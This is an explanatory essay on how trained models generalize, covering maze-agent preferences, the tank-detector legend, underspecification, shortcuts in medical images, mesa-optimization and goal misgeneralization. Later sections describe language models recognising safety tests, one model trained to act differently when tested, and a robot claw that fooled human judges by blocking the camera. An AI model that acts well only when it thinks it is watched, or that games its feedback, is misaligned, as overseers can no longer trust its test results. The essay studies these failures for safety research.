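Brown and Young designed their maze experiments to find out how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues later. Each agent was a convolutional network that received an image of an 8-by-8 maze and moved one square at a time. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each move before that. Each training stage lasted three million moves and kept the same goal, but every episode used a new maze.

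The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained a separate copy of every agent on each of the eight red or black objects. They left blue out of the second stage because the network would have processed it in the same way as red. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

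For the tests, Brown and Young placed two objects in each maze. They used 24 objects, whose colours and shapes included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Every agent attempted 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs. An agent's "preference" is how often it reached one object before the other. The 108 agents had never faced such a choice in training, so their rewards did not determine what they would do.

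The agents' choices were fairly coherent rather than random. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent goes to one object rather than the other, as chess ratings predict results. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure averages over nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze, and leaves out pairs where an agent was almost indifferent.

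Among the one-stage agents, shape usually had more influence than colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, the cross shape had the strongest influence on what agents pursued. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

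Across the two-stage agents, goals from the first stage persisted through the second. For example, the agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Neither appeared in the second stage, so the agent was neither rewarded nor penalised for pursuing them there. Because earlier goals persisted, agents that had trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects. Swapping the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a colour or shape, but it made little difference if they had nothing in common.

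### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from a description of its training. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. All ten numbers start at the same value.
2. A table of *saliencies* converts the ten numbers into a value for each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus that of its shape. The table also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.
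3. The probability that the simulated agent goes to an object is e^v for that object, divided by the sum of e^v for both objects and 1. The 1 stands for the possibility of reaching neither.
4. For each training stage, 100 gradient steps adjust the ten numbers to make reaching the goal more probable. A bonus for randomness slows the rise and would stop it when the goal's value reached a fixed level.
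5. The next stage starts with the numbers from the end of the previous one. After the last stage, the values of the features give the predicted choices.

The saliency table, the starting value and the strength of the randomness bonus contain 57 adjustable numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted these to the observed choices, using the same 57 for all the agents.

A calculation with the fitted numbers shows how the method accounts for the effect of an earlier goal. For simplicity, the ten numbers start at zero, and each stage runs until the goal's value reaches its fixed level of 1.433. After training on red crosses alone, the cross shape has a value of 0.965 and red has 0.468. If training starts with red diamonds instead, red reaches 0.800 and the cross shape falls slightly below zero. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.602 when training on red crosses begins, so this second stage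 adds only 0.831. Red ends at 1.071 and the cross shape at 0.362. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young point out that their method closely resembles a 1972 model of such learning.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well the method predicts. It is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, and it grows as they differ more. The table compares the method with simpler ones, first on agents whose choices were not used in the fitting, and then on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents.

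| Prediction method | Error on held-out agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both goals, but not their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using both goals gave much better predictions than using only the last one, which is good evidence that early training has a lasting influence. The evidence that the order of the goals matters is weaker, because ignoring order raised the error on held-out agents by less than the standard error of the measurement, although it made more difference in the harder test. The method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases, or 79.03% excluding mazes where the agent reached neither object, but both percentages come from data used in the fitting. Fitting scores separately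 to each agent's choices reduces the error to 0.092, so even in these mazes the training history, as the method uses it, does not fully explain the behaviour.

The preference for shapes matches earlier findings about convolutional networks and may not hold for other architectures. Brown and Young used one training algorithm and at most two stages, and with a single run per agent they could not measure how much the random starting weights contributed. They suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and early goals. The method is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because it needs a list of the features an agent might respond to. Brown and Young chose the colours and shapes in their mazes, so they could test every pair of objects, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

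## What a passed test shows and what it does not

Nobody can list everything a network might respond to in a photograph or text, so developers mostly judge it by its answers on examples held out from training. A well-known machine learning story describes a network that passed this test perfectly but was useless.

### The tank story

In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, then tested it on the other 100 photographs, and it classified every one correctly. The Pentagon soon handed the network back because it had done no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead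 of the tanks.

Yudkowsky tells this story as a parable that may or may not be true. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, traces it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who introduced it as a "legend". In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words but left out "the legend of".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern collected many more versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other. In the Dreyfus article, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In some versions, the network fails on held-out photographs from the same collection. That would be ordinary memorisation, a different problem that a held-out test does catch.

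The tank story probably began as a question asked in the 1960s. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He pointed out from the audience that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern suspects that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who looked for tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Their group's image processing removed differences in overall brightness, so if Gwern has identified the right talk, Fredkin's guess was probably wrong. The Army classified the project's final reports, and Gwern thinks people came to retell the question as fact because nobody published an answer.

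### A hundred correct answers out of a hundred

The perfect score in the story is good evidence that the network's error rate is low on the kind of photograph tested. If that error rate is p, the network classifies 100 randomly drawn photographs of that kind correctly with probability (1 − p)^100. For an error rate of 3%, this is 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. With 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. The test also rules out pure memorisation, because a network that had only memorised its training photographs would have to guess on new ones, and would get all 100 right about once in 10^30 attempts.

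The calculation holds only for photographs drawn in the same way as the test photographs. The researchers in the story never photographed a tank in sunshine, so the held-out set could not have contained one, however large it was. The test therefore sets no limit on the error rate for such photographs. Suppose half of the Army's photographs showed tanks, and tanks were equally common in sunny and cloudy ones. A network that responds only to the weather would get half of them right, however many were cloudy. If the Army had photographed tanks only in sunshine and empty forest only under cloud, the same network would have got every photograph wrong.

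The 200 photographs in the tank story were taken on only a few days, so they were a very small sample of the weather, and more photographs from the same days would not have helped. A random split also puts photographs from each day in both the training set and the test set. Researchers who work with medical images avoid a similar problem by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. In the tank story, even holding out whole days would not have revealed the mistake, because every day with tanks was cloudy.

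A network can also score well on average and still fail on rare cases that do belong to the training distribution. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a tank in sunshine, and the network gets all of those wrong and the rest right. Its error rate is 1%, within the 3% limit, and a test of 100 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no such picture. The network that classified celebrities' hair color well overall but did badly on blond men had the same problem on a larger scale.

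### Equal scores from different networks

If the researchers in the story had trained fifty networks instead of one, all with perfect scores, some might have learned to recognise tanks and others the weather. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies this possibility and calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favours the one its developers would want.

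A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only this difference. If the rate is 0.2 per day, patients might be infectious for one day with β = 1.2, or for 20 days with β = 0.25. Both fit the early case numbers equally well, but the share of the population ill at the same time peaks at 1.5% in the first case and 48% in the second. The forecast that training produces depends on the starting values of β and D.

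In the tank story, a network that recognised tanks could also have scored 100%, so the researchers could not have used the test to choose between that network and the one they trained. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the unwanted cue improves the test score, as colour did in Colored MNIST.

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the starting weights. They then gave every copy a "stress test" on data that differed from the training data in a known way. In one case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table shows the average accuracy,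 with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger, pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Photographs with altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
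| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones. However, these differences are small compared with the drop that all the copies share. Accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary photographs to about 20% on pixelated ones whatever the seed, so most of that loss comes from something the copies have in common, such as the training data or the architecture.

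The random seed had a larger effect in a language task. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the 100 resulting models' ratings all had a correlation with human ratings of between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had the models compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and American employment figures was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. A developer could not have told from the ordinary test score which kind of model a training run had produced.

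Changing the seed finds only some of the rules that fit. Teney and colleagues searched for others by training several models at once and penalizing any two that responded to the same changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave the same answers to most training and held-out questions but relied on different parts of the pictures. They conclude that, without further assumptions, held-out scores cannot identify the model that will do best on a different kind of data.

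Gwern cites several studies in which researchers tested existing image classifiers on newly collected pictures. Accuracy usually fell only a little, and the classifiers with the best original scores typically remained the best. These results are compatible with the finding above because a held-out score can help developers choose between a network that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time, even if it does not help with fifty networks that all score 75.9%. The new pictures also resembled the old ones much more closely than a pixelated photograph does.

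### Documented shortcuts

People often cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background as an example of a network that learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally", as Gwern points out. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its answers, and most did.

Something very close to the tank story really happened to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. His group wanted to identify 54 classes of insects, which it kept in vials of alcohol in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol each day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the answer, showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich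 called this "the oldest mistake in the book" in a comment that Gwern reproduces.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from medicine. *RoentMod*, a paper about a tool for altering chest X-rays, lists three well-established sources of shortcuts in medical images: differences between hospitals or wards, medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and signs of a patient's age, sex or size.

Chest drains are an example of the third. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.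 AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the public test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain. A good overall score on such data depends largely on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, but the classifier would be most useful for patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

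Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a newer network pre-trained on X-rays and medical reports (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without). They warn that some of the drain labels are wrong. Three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but contained one. The result is therefore equally weak evidence for and against a shortcut in MedCLIP.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. The COVID-negative images came from a single American hospital, and the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly. The networks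 did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

Saliency maps often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, because their style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, but they show that the marker itself changed the prediction, which a saliency map alone cannot establish.

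A shortcut can also be invisible to the people who collect the data. Photoacoustic imaging uses laser pulses and ultrasound to show, for example, how much oxygen the blood carries. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found that each of four machines of the same make and model left its own pattern of noise in the images. Networks trained to identify the machine reached an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the images for known faults. With colour information, networks reached 0.98 from a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres.

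Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that mostly affects the legs, and controlled what share of the sick patients' images came from each of two machines. When machine and disease were unrelated in the training data, the networks did equally well on images from both machines. When the two were moderately correlated, the network was accurate only on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one. When they were perfectly correlated, its answers depended only on the machine. The researchers created these correlations deliberately, so the experiment proves that such a failure is possible but not that it has happened in a clinic. The same correlation could easily arise by accident, for instance if a hospital with many severe cases used one machine and a screening centre used another.

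Whether a cue counts as a shortcut can depend on how people will use the classifier, which a held-out test score does not reflect. Dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with purple ink, and one commercial network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if it was marked. D'Amour and colleagues regard this as a fault, because the ink already reflects the judgement that the network is supposed to help a doctor make. Gwern replies that the ink is real information about what a doctor thought, and that using it is desirable if it improves diagnoses in practice. There will be no ink to use if the network screens patients before any doctor examines them. If it gives a second opinion afterwards, the ink may help, although the second opinion is then less independent of the first.

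### Whether modern practice prevents such failures

Gwern accepts that biased data sets exist but argues that a modern image classifier would be very unlikely to fail like the one in the story. Developers routinely standardise the brightness of their pictures and also train on copies that are brighter, darker, cropped or flipped (*augmentation*), so overall brightness is of little use as a cue. Convolutional networks pick up edges and shapes more readily than averages. Most are pre-trained on varied pictures in many categories, and a trick that works for one category seldom works for the others. If a heat map highlighted the sky instead of the tank, the developers would notice the problem before anyone used the network.

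This argument is convincing for brightness. But augmentation removes only the cues that the developers thought to vary, and a brightened or flipped X-ray still shows the chest drain. Varied data help only if the variety is unrelated to the labels. The COVID-19 images came from many places, but as a group they still differed from the other images, which all came from one hospital.

Pre-training did not prevent the COVID-19 shortcuts either, as DeGrave and colleagues had started from a network trained on ImageNet. When they kept that network's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, performance at other hospitals fell just as much. Pre-training on medical images may do more. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that adapting such models can make them depend less on how an image was taken. It also points out that a model may contain information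 about the scanner or hospital without using it for its answers.

Heat maps have the best record, since they exposed the bubbles, the side markers and the noise of the photoacoustic machines. They show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features in those parts it uses. A drain runs into the chest, so a map that highlights the chest could look reassuring even if the network is detecting the drain. Testing on images from another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a shortcut will pass the second test too.

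Gwern also argues that biased data are a self-limiting problem, because the mistakes a network makes in use become new examples for the next round of training. But if a network misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, the image becomes a useful example only after a doctor makes the right diagnosis.

The documented cases support part of Gwern's position. Most of these networks got worse without becoming useless, and all but the commercial skin classifier were research models, so they do not prove that such failures are common in products. But a partial failure may be harder to notice than the one in the story. A network that scores 0.770 on untreated patients still looks as if it works, especially if the published figure is an average over treated and untreated patients.

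### When a model can recognise the test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, which image classifiers can do only by accident. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from safety and ability tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each company in the comparison scored highest among that company's models. If a model can make this distinction, "behave well" and "behave well in tests" are two rules that fit every test result equally well. Adding more tests that the model can recognise does not show which rule it learned.

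Good behaviour in such a test is therefore evidence mainly about situations that the model takes for tests. This does not mean that the model behaves worse elsewhere. Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests when asked, not whether recognising a test changes their behaviour, and the evidence on the second question is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another that found little change in behaviour when models remarked that they were being tested. The same paper reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

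## When a wrong concept becomes a wrong objective

A classifier that has learned the wrong concept makes mistakes on whatever pictures people show it. The same error can do more harm in a system that uses the concept to choose actions, because the system then picks the cases that score highest on that concept.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice shows it flights she chose in the past, and it searches for three weights (for cost, stops and night travel) that explain her choices. Her real preferences correspond to −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant happens to settle on +1, −5 and +2. The table shows the two training choices from their example and an invented choice that the assistant faces later.

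| | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First training choice** | | | | | |
| Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| **Second training choice** | | | | | |
| Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Alternative | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
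| Alternative | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| **New choice** | | | | | |
| Flight A | 3 | 0 | no | −3 | 3 |
| Flight B | 4 | 1 | no | −9 | −1 |
| Flight C | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights penalize stops heavily, and every alternative had a stop, so both give the top score to each flight Alice picked. The assistant then books flight C, the worst of the three for Alice. If the airline added an even more expensive night flight, the assistant would book that one instead.

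### Rules, learned objectives and represented goals

Researchers can find out what a classifier's learned rule depends on by changing one feature of the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on X-rays.

A *learned objective* is a goal that describes how a system behaves. The flight assistant's learned objective is to book expensive non-stop flights at night. Evidence for a learned objective comes from new situations in which different goals call for different actions. In those situations, the system should keep reaching the same kind of outcome, even if that takes actions it never needed in training. The idea adds little for a system that only sorts pictures. Shah and colleagues are willing to say that the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies had the goal of detecting snow, but this gives us no predictions beyond those we get from the rule "answer wolf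 if there is snow".

A *represented goal* is a part of a system that represents an outcome and guides the system's choices. The flight assistant has one, because it uses its three weights to score each flight and books the one with the highest score. Changing the +2 to −3 will change its bookings. Researchers cannot establish from behaviour alone that a neural network has such a part. They have to find it and show that changing it changes what the network does.

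*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) says that a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Its clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of how its actions change the world and another of how much reward each state brings. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the total reward. If its reward model is wrong, predicting more accurately where its actions lead makes it better at pursuing the wrong outcomes.

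### Learned optimizers

PlaNet's designers built planning into it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses the possibility that a network might come to plan without anyone intending it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and its designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, not on what its behaviour achieves.

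Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. If it finds a network that runs its own search, there are two optimizers, with two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its goal the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the loss or reward function, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. Making the mesa-objective match that function is the *inner alignment* problem, and making the function match what the programmers want is the *outer alignment* problem.

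In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to a door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object. The ambiguity is the same as with the peaches on dark cloth, except that an agent that learned the wrong concept would use its maze-solving skill to pursue it.

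Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour a search over a stock of ready-made responses. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the number of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend, and the world contains N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of searching by itself costs f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. Each situation then gets

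(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation and no search, each kind gets 100 bits, and every bit of search ability lowers that total by 4 bits. With 100 kinds, each gets only 10 bits without search, and every bit of search ability adds half a bit. Using all the training for search would then double the total for each kind to 20 bits. The more varied the situations, the greater the advantage of building a network that works out what to do in each one as it arises.

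A search can also be compact. In a long enough maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a bias towards simplicity could favour the method. A limit on computing time favours stored responses, because looking one up is faster than searching. All this is theory, and Hubinger and colleagues gave no clear example of a trained network that had learned to search. They thought any demonstration in 2019 would have been artificial, and that researchers could not see well enough inside networks to recognise an optimizer reliably.

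Ngo and colleagues cite experiments that found signs of planning in game-playing networks that nobody built to plan, and internal representations that helped agents find routes in unfamiliar places. They also cite a study of small networks of the type used for language, which found a simple optimization algorithm inside them, along with the objective it worked on. When Ngo and colleagues wrote, the extent to which larger systems plan in this way was still an open question, but they expected such planning to become more common because it makes good use of limited data.

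### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Researchers can study learned objectives without settling what happens inside a network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) does this with reinforcement learning agents. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capabilities.

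The formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. In the first, the agent pursues a goal, and the probability is an average over many possible goals. In the second, the agent is a "device", a fixed table that assigns an action to each observation, and the probability is an average over many possible tables. An agent counts as misgeneralizing if its reward is low and its paths are more probable under the goal explanation.

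The researchers tried this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal had been in training, the method gave a 0.9999 probability that something goal-directed had produced them. For paths that wandered until they hit a familiar route, it gave 0.07. A script generated the paths, so this tested only the definition and not a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how probable each goal is.

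Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that covers any learning system, including those that don't represent a goal. They call a model's behaviour *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. They call the model *capable* of a task if a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

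The capability condition can change how a case is classified. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to fetch a coin from one fixed place might not recognise the coin anywhere else, and so run competently to the wrong spot. This case fits their definition, but it fits Shah and colleagues' definition only if brief tuning would get the agent to fetch coins from other places. Otherwise, Shah and colleagues would say the agent lacked an ability. The condition excludes systems that could not have done what people wanted, but it doesn't specify how much tuning is allowed, and Shah and colleagues call this part of their definition provisional.

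### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

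Next they trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin, and larger shares helped more. Nearly 1% of the celebrity photographs were contrary examples, but that had not been enough.

An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere.

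The programmers wanted the agent to get the coin, but running to the end of the level also fits other goals, such as going right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues could tell these goals apart because each agent had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through it and kept going right, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor behaved as if the goal was to go right, even though the critic's estimates favoured reaching the wall.

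Two of their other environments varied the kind of proxy. In one, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They followed colour and chose the gem 89% of the time, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape. In the other, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the keys displayed in their inventory at the top of the screen. The agents had never received a reward for collecting keys, but in training, doing so had always let them open more chests.

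### Shields, guides and needless questions

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, another environment in which a useful step towards a goal stops being useful. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

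The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and tested them in episodes of 200. These agents kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The 25-step agents' behaviour lay somewhere between the intended goal and the extreme version of the wrong one, which would be to prefer shields at all times. The rules of the game were the same in the test, and the agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters.

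An agent can pursue a wrong objective while it is still learning. In another grid, agents earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster the more of them were left. At first the agents were so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased their reward. They then became good enough to destroy nearly all the trees, and earned almost no reward for a long time before they learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agents could not recover, so continued training corrects a wrong objective only if the damage is reversible.

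Shah and colleagues found their next example of misgeneralization by chance, in an agent from earlier research. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first, gaining points for a correct visit and losing points for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers swapped the expert for a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information that it was losing points. When its view was turned upside down, the same agent got stuck and lost far fewer points.

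A model can pursue an unintended objective without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in a prompt, without changing its weights. In each example, a computer asked a person for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt described a computer that gives the answer once it knows all the values. Every example had included at least one question, so the examples fitted both "ask for what you need to know" and "always ask something first".

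Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The failure has continued to appear in artificial environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports it in agents trained by the standard method of randomly varying the environment, in this case a grid world. The paper finds that methods are more robust to the failure if they select training environments by how far the agent falls short of the best possible result.

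### Specification gaming

In all these cases the feedback was correct. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the feedback. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that people trained to grasp a ball by judging video of its attempts. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The judges gave this bad behaviour a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. One way to classify a failure is therefore to ask what score the behaviour would have received in training.

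It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned an unintended objective. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences so that it would be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. The advice would then be a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have approved of the advice.

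If the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal to InstructGPT's shoplifting tips, the model generalized wrongly from good feedback; if they would have preferred the tips, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and others not, in which case neither explanation fits well. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because adding more harmful questions to the training data would help against misgeneralization but would reinforce the bad answers if the labellers had the wrong instructions.

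### Whether the goals are only habits

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to talk of goals. Perhaps an agent has only habits, such as jumping at obstacles and moving right, and "goal" is just the observer's word for their combined effect. Hubinger and colleagues grant that one can attribute a goal to anything. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this objective is useless for predicting what the cap will do.

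A goal is a better description than a list of habits if it is shorter and predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. Suppose an agent on an open 20-by-20 grid always takes a shortest path to one particular square. A table listing one of four moves for each of the 400 squares takes 800 bits. Describing the goal takes about 9 bits to name the target square, plus a general rule for finding shortest paths. Someone who had watched the agent on half the squares could use the goal to predict where it would end up from the other half, but their table would still have 200 blank entries. Similarly, Brown and Young fitted preference scores to some of their agents' choices, and those scores would not have predicted the remaining choices so well if the choices had been unrelated habits.

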